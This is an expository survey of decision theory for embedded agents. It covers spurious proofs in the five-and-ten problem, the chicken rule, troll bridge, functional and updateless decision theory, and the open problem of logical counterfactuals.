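An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this choice to show how a reasonable-looking program can go wrong. In outline, their agent and its universe are:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    search for a long time for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
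        with x and y taken from 0, 5, 10
    if some proof has x > y: return 5
    otherwise:               return 10
```

The agent takes the $5 bill only if it can prove that this pays more than taking the $10 bill. If its proof search is long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though $10 is more. Let F be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose F is provable. A long enough search finds the proof, which has x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
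2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of F is true.
3. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of F is true as well.
4. PA can follow this reasoning from the source code, so it proves □F → F.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

The agent has made no logical error and believes nothing false. It has proved that if it takes the $10 bill, it gets nothing, and this is true as a material implication because the agent doesn't take the bill. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Further thought doesn't help, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10 bill and so never sees what it would get.

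People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". This prediction is odd but harmless, because it concerns the worse option. A formal agent, however, can know that it will take the $5 and make a similarly odd prediction about taking the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because $10 is the default and only $5 needs a proof. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what both actions pay, then take the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 here, since the correct values follow almost immediately from the code of U. This method isn't safe in general, because the correct proof gets longer as the universe becomes harder to analyse, while a spurious proof stays short because it doesn't depend on the universe's details, so the agent may find the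 spurious proof first.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* separates the agent from the program that searches for proofs. The agent receives a proof that some action is best, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious searcher can look only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10. Checking that each proof is valid therefore does not ensure a good choice. The same failure could happen by accident if a designer has the agent examine actions with short proofs first. If the action that is hard to analyse happens to yield 0, the agent may choose correctly while relying on a spurious proof, and a test would not reveal the problem.

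### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that Vladimir Slepnev reported in 2011. Before evaluating anything, the agent checks, for each action a, whether PA proves A() ≠ a. If so, it takes action a immediately. This is usually called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. The original form needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given sentence is provable.

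Suppose that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If PA proved A() ≠ a, the agent would do a, making the proven statement false. So there is no such proof, and the agent never has to act on the rule. Now suppose that PA proved "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". PA also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the code of U, so it would prove A() ≠ 10, which it cannot. The agent therefore finds only the correct values and takes the $10. By the same argument, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs its code, and it cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

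*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines whether a better search could make the rule unnecessary. The agent has an oracle and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs. It goes down each list and stores the first payoff that PA proves the action would bring, then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. Each stored payoff is either the true one or the first on its list. If PA proves a false payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent won't take that action. PA then proves every payoff for the action, so the agent stores the first one on the list.

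In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the list for the $10 bill starts with 0 and the list for the $5 bill starts with 5. If PA proved that the agent leaves the $10 bill, the agent would store 0 for that bill and 5 for the other, so it would leave the $10 bill. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent leaves the $10 bill. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only kind of search that guarantees the best available payoff, whatever the true payoffs are, is one that starts every list with the highest possible payoff. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent will not take an action would make that action look as good as possible.

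The theorem assumes that payoffs depend only on the action taken and that Peano arithmetic can prove each action's payoff. Even so, Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code.

### Searching with a time limit

Real programs have no oracle. According to a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the first versions of these agents had a time limit instead. Suppose an agent collects all the proofs of "if A() = a then U() ≥ u" that it can find by its deadline, then takes the action with the highest u. If the formal system is sound, whatever the agent proved about the action it takes must be true, so it receives at least the highest payoff it proved for any action. In Newcomb's problem, with enough time, the agent proves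 that one-boxing pays at least $1,000,000. It must receive at least that much, which it can do only by taking one box.

This approach removes the oracle and gives a guarantee, but only for payoffs that the agent has time to prove. The designer sets the deadline in the agent's code, and the universe's code does not specify how long it must be. If the non-spurious proof for the best action is too long, the guarantee does not cover that action.

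### Versions in provability logic

Although nobody can build an agent with an oracle, it is often possible to calculate what one would do. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate such agents into GL. In its example, the universe pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if it can prove that this pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Write a for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the universe pays 10". The two programs become

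- a ↔ □(a → u)
- u ↔ a

Substituting a for u gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is a tautology, PA proves it, so a is true and the agent takes action 1. Larger problems have more complicated equations, but a theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution as long as the agent's formula refers to actions and outcomes only inside boxes. This condition suits an agent that cannot run its universe and has to reason about it by proof. An ordinary computer can find the solution, so researchers can study exactly how these agents behave.

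The standard agent of this kind is *modal UDT*. It is named after updateless decision theory, which chooses a response to each observation without first updating on it, though this makes no difference in problems without observations. Modal UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof, it takes a default action. The chicken rule is implicit, because a proof that the agent will not take an action would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome.

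Soares and Fallenstein apply the same procedure to a version of their virus blackmail in which the researcher predicts the agent's choice from its original code. The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing. There is no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but there is a proof that refusing does, because the copy the researcher examines would also refuse, so the agent refuses.

A more general result applies to every problem that the logic can prove is fair, meaning that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. For each such problem, adding a certain true sentence to PA lets modal UDT get the best outcome any program could get. The sentence can state the outcome of each action, but a strong enough assumption about the consistency of PA also works. No single version of modal UDT does best on every fair problem, because for any version, someone can write a problem that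 computes what that version would do and rewards only agents that do something else.

Soares and Fallenstein describe other limits. The procedure needs a proof that an action leads to a particular outcome, and there may be no such proof if the environment involves chance or contains other agents that are searching for proofs about this one. Being able to predict others can also hurt the agent. In a game devised by Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who expects the agent to predict them perfectly writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

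The procedure also gives bad answers about other programs. Suppose a program always returns "low", and high, medium and low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never returns "medium", so it also proves that if the program returns "medium", the payoff is 3. The procedure may then give "medium" as the program's best choice. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a program this simple is any more an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it. But if implication gives the right answer only when an agent evaluates its own actions, it's doubtful that implication captures what "would happen" means.

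### Adding uncertainty

Demski and Garrabrant argue that giving a proof-based agent some uncertainty about itself often isn't enough to avoid the difficulty. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof when it reasons about that case.

They prefer *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random and learns what happens. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. The agent can ensure this by doing something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, much as under the chicken rule.

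Exploration can still mislead an agent about how good an action is. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. If the agent steals only as a rare random exploration, the theft may go unpunished, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may dismiss it as a one-off. An agent that steals as a matter of policy doesn't get the job, so exploration makes stealing look better than it is.

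### The troll bridge

The chicken rule has a weakness. It never fires if PA is sound, but PA cannot prove this about itself. As far as PA can tell, the agent might take some action precisely because PA had proved that it wouldn't. *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that exploits this. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll does so exactly when PA is inconsistent:

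| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent stays | 0 |
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | +10 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |

If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians think, a one-line program that always crosses would get 10. The agent in the problem takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and stays if it finds no proof. This design handles the five-and-ten problem correctly. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

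1. Suppose that T is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that it pays 0.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can therefore prove anything at all about crossing, including that it pays 10. It can also verify that it has this proof and that the proof makes the agent cross. So PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, and is inconsistent.
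5. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. This shows that if T is provable, T is true.
6. PA can follow all of this, so by Löb's theorem it proves T.

The agent also proves that staying pays 0, and so it stays.

A reader of *Troll Bridge* pointed out that its argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proof. The post responds by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge in that case.

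The same argument defeats several of the repairs. One repaired agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It crosses if its probability of crossing is zero, which is the chicken rule again, and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, it would never cross to maximise utility, so if it did cross, it would be because of the rule, and the bridge would blow up. By Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain that crossing yields −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001.

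If the agent explores at random, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore, and a similar proof still works. The post adds, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical sentences) may cross safely many times, then find the argument and stop. A simple learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs can avoid this problem. The troll can still blow up the bridge when the agent explores, but if the agent starts out optimistic enough about crossing, it crosses every time and collects 10.

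### Is it a mistake to refuse?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* argued that the agent reasons correctly about the kind of agent it is. It crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good, and such a proof would show that its own logic, Peano arithmetic, is consistent. A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, so if an agent with this code crossed, Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. These readers accepted that needing certainty about the consistency of one's logic may be unfortunate, but said that the designer built the agent to need it.

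The post accepts that a purely proof-based agent has reason not to cross, since such an agent cannot weigh risks, but it objects to the agent's reasoning. The agent is certain that crossing would lead to disaster, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, when it should be unsure what would happen. The post compares this to EDT in the smoking lesion problem, because the agent treats its own action as evidence of a hidden defect.

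In the discussion, the author described a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves but rejects it, reasoning that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. A defender replied that players who doubt their own skill may be right to avoid such moves. The author conceded this, and objected only to rejecting a move solely because making it would supposedly predict later mistakes.

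The author also conceded that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sensibly, but didn't concede this for the agent that uses probabilities. That seems right, because an agent that can weigh risks should be willing to cross when it thinks its logic is probably consistent and the possible loss is tiny. If it would refuse however small the loss, its refusal is hard to defend as caution.

Each proposed solution has a drawback. Without the chicken rule, the agent could again find the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. One reader suggested that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof, but that proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other estimates are still poor.

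The author prefers to let the agent learn the consequences of its actions from experience, even where this conflicts with what it could prove. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges could then still expect 10 from crossing. The same reader worried that an agent willing to disregard a valid proof here might disregard others where they matter. The author answered that the proof establishes only an implication, and that an implication about an action the agent doesn't take need not describe what would happen if the agent took it.

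## Supposing that a computation had a different output

The agent that stays off the troll's bridge has proved a true implication about crossing, but this doesn't show what would happen if it crossed. Functional decision theory (FDT) instead gives the agent a separate rule for imagining its options. The agent supposes that its decision function, the mathematical function its program computes, had returned a different action, and works out what else would have been different.

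A deterministic program returns only one output for a given input, so it is mathematically false to suppose that it returned a different one. Such a supposition is called a *logical counterfactual*. Functional decision theory (FDT) depends on logical counterfactuals, but there is no agreed definition of them.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as though it were determining the output of the computation it runs, and therefore the output of every copy and accurate simulation of that computation. He wanted a single rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and still smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

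Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem look alike, but Yudkowsky argued that a CDT agent would treat them differently if it could bind itself in advance. It would commit to one-boxing but not to giving up smoking, because quitting would not prevent cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the idea into FDT in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presented it to academic philosophers. FDT uses Pearl's graphs, as CDT does, but adds nodes for mathematical facts, such as the value of 6288 + 1048. One of these nodes stands for the output of the agent's own decision function, and FDT intervenes on it instead of on the act:

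FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is its graph and x is what it has observed. Inside the brackets, FDT(P, G, x) names the node for the procedure's output on those inputs. The self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a node for this output without knowing its value. CDT conditions on x, while FDT uses x only to select the node on which to intervene. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing.

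The graph for Newcomb's problem looks like this:

```
decision function ---> act ------------------------> payoff
        |                                              ^
        +------------> prediction ---> opaque box -----+
```

### The two standard cases

Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate. If the agent supposes that its decision function outputs "one box", the opaque box has a 0.99 chance of being full. If it supposes that the function outputs "both boxes", that chance is 0.01. The expected value of one-boxing is $990,000 and that of two-boxing is $11,000, as under EDT, so FDT takes one box. Unlike EDT, FDT keeps only the correlations that run through the decision function. In the smoking lesion problem, the function has an arrow to the act but none to the cancer, so the chance of cancer is the same under both suppositions and the agent smokes.

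An FDT agent takes one box even though expecting to do so makes it 99 percent sure that the million is there. To consider taking both, it has to suppose that its function returned "both boxes", and under that supposition the opaque box is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument in the same way. They compare changing the act while holding the function fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. A causal decision theorist can reply that the contents of the box really are fixed. The two sides disagree about which supposition should guide a choice, and the formula is based on FDT's answer but doesn't justify it.

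In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, one decision function has arrows to both players' acts. Setting it to "cooperate" yields $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" yields $1,000, so both copies cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares extend this to ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote and each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. CDT agents stay at home unless they expect the other nine to vote. FDT agents vote because they regard the ten decisions as outputs of the same reasoning. A single node can plausibly represent exact copies, but it is less clear that it can represent ten people who merely think alike.

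### The missing operation

Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operation, "true", that would take any mathematical statement and return the probabilities that would hold if the statement were true. They say it isn't clear how to define this operation, so they require someone to supply the graph G instead. Pearl showed how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but there is no comparable method for working out how one mathematical fact depends on another. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

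Ordinary logic can't determine what would happen if a computation had a different output, because everything follows from a contradiction. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, considers a definition on which an event depends on the decision function if it follows logically from the function's output. Suppose action a has a better outcome than action b, so that FDT should return a. The statement "the function returns b" is then false, so it implies anything, including that b has a better outcome than a. FDT should therefore return b. This resembles the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem.

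Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises a related problem about the probabilities that FDT needs to calculate expected utility. An agent that makes the false supposition presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, but basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. The agent is then certain of some premises but not of what follows from them, which violates the laws of probability.

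Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is limited because the mathematician doesn't yet know which of the two is impossible, whereas an agent that has worked out its own choice knows that any other output is impossible.

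### What a definition would have to deliver

Consider three short programs. In the first two, `score` is a subroutine that weighs up the situation described by x:

```
decide(x):
    if score(x) >= 0: return "one box"
    otherwise:        return "both boxes"

forecast(x):
    if score(x) < 0:  return "both boxes"
    otherwise:        return "one box"

constant(x):
    return "one box"
```

The agent runs `decide` and the predictor runs `forecast`. These two programs have different code but return the same answer on every input. An unrelated machine runs `constant`. Suppose the score for Newcomb's problem is positive, so that all three programs return "one box".

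Suppose that `decide` had returned "both boxes". A useful definition should imply that `forecast` would also have returned "both boxes" and that `constant` would still have returned "one box". The actual outputs don't distinguish `forecast` from `constant`, since all three are mathematically necessary. One could require the programs to agree on every input, but no algorithm can check this for every pair of programs. A predictor's program may also agree with the agent's usually but not always.

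A definition must also specify what happens to the agent's choices in other situations. Schwarz asks whether an agent may hold its answers to other problems fixed when it supposes that FDT gave a different answer to one problem. If it may not, it could choose an act in this problem because acting differently would be beneficial in another.

### Attempts at a definition

The simplest approach is for a designer to draw the graph by hand. If the designer uses one node for both `decide` and `forecast`, the agent takes one box. If the designer uses two nodes, each with an arrow from `score`, Pearl's intervention cuts the arrow from `score` to `decide` and leaves `forecast` unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes. FDT's formula does not determine which graph is correct. The method works when a person can see which parts of the world share the agent's function, but then the person is identifying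 those parts, which a definition was supposed to do.

Another idea is to accept only those consequences of the supposition that have short proofs. The proof that `forecast` agrees with `decide` takes a few lines, whereas refuting the supposition requires running `score`, which may take a long time, so the agent might find the useful consequences before the contradictions. However, the length of a proof depends on how the program is written. A programmer could add thousands of lines of pointless arithmetic to `forecast` without changing its output. The proof of agreement could then be longer than the refutation, and the agent would treat the padded predictor differently from the original even though both always make the same forecast. Demski and Garrabrant found the same weakness in agents that search for short proofs first.

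A third option is for the agent to treat its own output as uncertain until it has computed it. Suppose it gives probability 0.10 to `decide` returning "both boxes" and 0.095 to both programs returning it. Conditional on `decide` returning "both boxes", the probability that `forecast` does too is 0.095/0.10, or 0.95. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such an evidential version of FDT, but say they lack a definition of conditional probability that works for false mathematical statements. Once the agent has worked out what it will do, the same calculation for any other output is 0/0. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a standard Bayesian agent that knows its own code has this problem from the start, because ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth.

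If the agent always keeps some doubt, the calculation is defined but may still give a bad answer. In the earlier example, the better action looked worse because the agent believed it would take that action only if cosmic rays hit it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that this belief confirms itself, since the agent then avoids the better action unless a ray hits it.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, describes other philosophical accounts of impossible suppositions. Some rank impossible worlds by their similarity to the actual one, and others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. Kocurek suggests treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. This answers Schwarz's worry about probability, because the agent's word "not" can have an unusual meaning while the theorist's "not", which appears in the laws of probability, keeps its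 usual one. But only some changes of meaning are reasonable, and Kocurek accepts that the reasonable ones vary with context. For the three programs, someone would still have to explain why a reasonable reinterpretation changes `forecast` but not `constant`.

### The cost of staying uncertain about one's own choice

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) proves a limit on agents that compare their options by conditional probability. Hoang divides an agent into a system that forms beliefs and a system that makes decisions. A decision is bad if, according to the agent's own beliefs, the expected reward conditional on making it is lower than the expected reward conditional on making some alternative decision. Hoang shows that there is a decision problem with n options in which the agent must assign probability at least 1 − 1/n to making a bad decision.

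The proof uses n opaque boxes, of which the agent takes one. A predictor knows the probability the agent assigns to taking each box. The predictor puts a reward in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n and leaves the others empty. There is always such a box, since the probabilities add up to 1. The agent can work out where the reward is, but it assigns a probability of at most 1/n to taking that box. With two boxes at 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the reward is in the second, and the agent thinks it will probably take the first.

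The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent uses ordinary conditional expectations.
- It gives every option a probability above zero, so that these expectations are defined.
- It is certain that the predictor knows its probabilities and follows the rule for filling the boxes.

Hoang notes that near-certainty about the predictor's knowledge gives almost the same bound. The decision system could still take the full box, but the agent's beliefs about its own action would then be badly wrong. In this problem, therefore, the agent can't both predict itself accurately and choose well.

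This is a problem for the conditioning approach, but it doesn't show that logical counterfactuals have no satisfactory definition. The payoffs also depend on the agent's beliefs about its own choice, so the decision problem is not fair in the sense defined earlier. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, because its framework doesn't let the environment react to such beliefs. However, others can inspect a real machine and react to its beliefs.

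Hoang also calculates when conditioning favours one-boxing. Let p be the agent's probability that it will take one box, and let σ² be the variance, by the agent's lights, of the probability that the predictor will assign to this. The predictor shares the agent's prior, has at least as much data, and fills the box with the probability it assigns. With a small prize r and a large prize R, one-boxing is at least as good exactly when

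r/R ≤ σ² / (p(1 − p)).

If the predictor knows nothing that the agent doesn't, σ² is zero and the agent takes both boxes. Suppose instead that p is 0.5 and the predictor's figure is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The right-hand side is then 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, far above the usual r/R of 0.001, so the agent takes one box. The choice therefore depends on how much the predictor knows about the agent that the agent doesn't.

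### Supposing that one were a different agent

Schwarz doesn't see why FDT has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes here". This may be false, but it isn't impossible, since an agent with different code might take both. Barnett and Kocurek make similar proposals. The phrase "my decision function" can refer to the particular function that the agent's program computes, or to whichever function the agent happens to use. On the second reading, a different output just means that the agent has a different program.

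This works well if the predictor scans the agent. If the machine had contained a different program, the scan would have found that program and the forecast would have matched it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent imagines using another function f instead of its actual function d. They object that the predictor studied d, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating d as if it behaved like f, which is again impossible. But a predictor that scans whatever program is in the machine would have studied f.

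Their objection is stronger when the matching programs have separate origins. If a factory installs the same program in two robots, it is natural to suppose that choosing a different program would have changed both. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe calculators on opposite sides of the universe that humans and aliens built after discovering arithmetic independently. If one calculator had been built differently, we would have no reason to think the other would differ. FDT treats the calculators' answers to the same sum as outputs of a single function. Barnett's version can do the same for twins only by adding the assumption that they would still use the same decision function.

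Schwarz also argues that supposing a change in FDT itself affects too much. In his example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and he believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, the man would probably not exist. He values his existence even if it is miserable, so FDT recommends that he have children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this position live much worse lives than CDT agents. If the man instead supposes only that he is a different kind of agent, his father's choice stays the same.

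Kocurek thinks that people can usually avoid logical counterfactuals because they rarely know what their decision function is, but that an AI with access to its source code may not be able to. If the AI remains certain of its actual function while supposing a different output, the supposition is impossible again. But knowing its code doesn't require the AI to hold that certainty fixed when it supposes something else. Someone who knows they are in Paris can still suppose that they are in Rome, and a program that has read its own source can suppose that its source was different.

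### Which function is a machine computing?

Applying FDT also requires knowing which physical processes compute the agent's function. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) argues that there may be no fact about this. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and none wherever the first shows one. The two compute different functions if the minus sign has its usual meaning on the foreign calculator, but the same function if it means "positive" there. In MacAskill's view, the physical facts don't determine which description is right, so they don't determine whether a predictor is running the agent's function.

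The calculators are not a serious problem for FDT, because on either description we can work out the foreign display from the ordinary one. If we suppose that one had been different, we should suppose that the other had been different too. MacAskill's more general worry is harder to answer. Most accounts of physical computation allow one process to count as running many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, the agent might have to suppose that the economy would also change with its choice.

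In the discussion of MacAskill's critique, Demski replied that other decision theories also have trouble with agents that are physical computer programs, and that FDT is an attempt to address the problem directly. He would want an account of which computations are running for other purposes too, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering, and he agreed that a good account shouldn't imply that every algorithm is running everywhere. He pointed to modal UDT as a precise model in which an agent can consider actions it won't take. He also suggested that logical counterfactuals might be subjective, as a Bayesian's starting probabilities are, though he accepted that the additional indeterminacy is a disadvantage.

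MacAskill's other objection is that most predictors wouldn't run the agent's function. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An FDT agent would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although one-boxing was a main motivation for the theory. Demski suggests accepting this result. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. But how it works does seem to matter in Neal's example, where an impersonal predictor fills everyone's box according to what most people would do. Two-boxers then always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so FDT's answer there seems right.

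FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing somewhere between a crude statistic and an exact simulation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Demski replied that any theory of expected utility has such switching points, because a small change in value can alter which act is best. This is a fair answer if dependence comes in degrees, but FDT doesn't yet have a way to measure them.

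The question matters in practice for AI systems that are similar but not identical. In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog asked, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, whether changing the function of one version of Anthropic's model Claude would also change the function of the next version. The post argues that this question can't have an answer, because nothing determines how some mathematical facts would differ if others did. A reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, defends FDT's recommendations but leaves the problem of logical counterfactuals to others.

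Some researchers have recently tried to avoid the problem. In Vanessa Kosoy's approach, the agent learns how its environment responds to it instead of using logical counterfactuals. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, from July 2026, sketches a version of FDT meant to avoid the difficulties MacAskill and Schwarz identified. It also argues that decision theory starts to become game theory when a predictor forecasts what an agent would do in situations that may never arise.

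## Choosing a whole policy before taking in the evidence

An agent's payoff can depend partly on how it would respond to observations it never makes, because a predictor can react to those hypothetical responses. Choosing the best act for the observation the agent does make may therefore not be enough. One remedy is to choose a whole policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, and to evaluate policies using the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything.

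### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000, the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent sees which before it chooses. The problem now has two variants, because the predictor could forecast the agent's response to a full large box or to an empty one:

- In the full-box variant, the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.
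- In the empty-box variant, the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it empty, and so leave with nothing.

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about the response it forecasts, the four possible policies have these average payoffs:

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Full-box variant | Empty-box variant |
|---|---|---|---|
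| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take only the large box | Take both | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

CDT and EDT follow the policy in the last row because, once the agent knows what is in the large box, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whether it is full or empty. That policy averages $11,000 in either variant, while others average about $990,000.

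The best policies in the two variants are opposites. An agent that sees an empty large box should take the $1,000 in the full-box variant and leave it in the empty-box variant, although the boxes look the same. Leaving the $1,000 seems absurd to someone already looking at an empty box, but an agent with the best policy for the empty-box variant sees one only one time in 100.

Schwarz considers an FDT agent that sees two full boxes. The agent takes only the large box and leaves the $1,000 behind, because the large box would probably be empty if FDT recommended taking both.

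### Counterfactual mugging

In the transparent-box problem, agents that give up the $1,000 usually get a million. In Vladimir Nesov's 2009 *counterfactual mugging*, an agent that gives up money gets nothing in return. In the version that Demski and colleagues give, Omega flips a fair coin. The agent knows how the game works, including that Omega can predict it perfectly. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing otherwise.

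Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that could bind itself in advance would therefore commit to paying. After the coin lands heads, agents that follow CDT or EDT compare losing $10 with losing nothing, and refuse. An updateless agent pays, because it still evaluates its policy using the original even odds.

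The agent that pays gives up $10 for the sake of a course of events it knows did not happen, and it gets nothing back. Demski and colleagues compare this agent to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of all the agent's possible selves.

As in Newcomb's problem, an agent that updates might still pay if it could be the predictor's simulation. On hearing "heads", it may think it is as likely to be the simulation as the real agent. If it is the simulation, paying would gain the real agent $100 instead of costing it $10.

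### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Write p for the agent's *prior*, meaning its probabilities before any observation, u for its utility, and π* for the policy it actually follows. Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses the response to each observation o separately:

UDT 1.0: π*(o) = the available action a that maximises E_p[u | π*(o) = a].

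EDT would also condition on o. UDT 1.0 is updateless because it uses o only to identify which response it is choosing. Quining allows the formula to define π* in terms of itself. Inside the brackets, "π*(o) = a" means roughly "I do a", so if the agent already knows what it will do, it runs into the same undefined probabilities as EDT.

In 2010 Dai noticed that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues give an example in which someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again and tells it that this is the second time. The agent knows the payoffs throughout. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

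Let r be the prior probability that the agent presses red on the other occasion, and suppose that its choice now tells it nothing about that one. Then

- green: 10(1 − r)
- red: 5r

so UDT 1.0 presses red if r is above two thirds. If r is 0.9, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. The same reasoning applies on both occasions, so the agent presses red twice and collects $5 when it could have had $10. Its pessimism about itself turns out to be correct.

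Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, chooses all the responses together:

UDT 1.1: π* = the policy π that maximises E_p[u | π* = π].

The agent now compares four policies worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green both times. An agent using UDT 1.0 would also press green if nobody told it which occasion it was, because it would observe the same thing each time and a single decision would settle both choices.

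UDT 1.1 is much harder to compute than UDT 1.0. With two actions and 30 possible observations, there are more than a billion policies. Demski and colleagues think nobody could build a powerful agent that chooses all its responses in one calculation, because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation. They therefore see UDT 1.0 as the more promising starting point, despite its coordination problem. Yudkowsky and Soares instead prefer a form of FDT that chooses among policies.

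### When an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated

An updateless agent's policy can make its actions depend on evidence wherever that is worthwhile according to its prior, although the name suggests that the agent ignores evidence. Demski and colleagues show this with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some demonstration flips before the official one.

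Suppose first that, if the official flip lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing those same demonstration flips. Let h be the probability of heads given the demonstration. Paying costs $10 with probability h and earns $100 with probability 1 − h, so it is worth

100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h.

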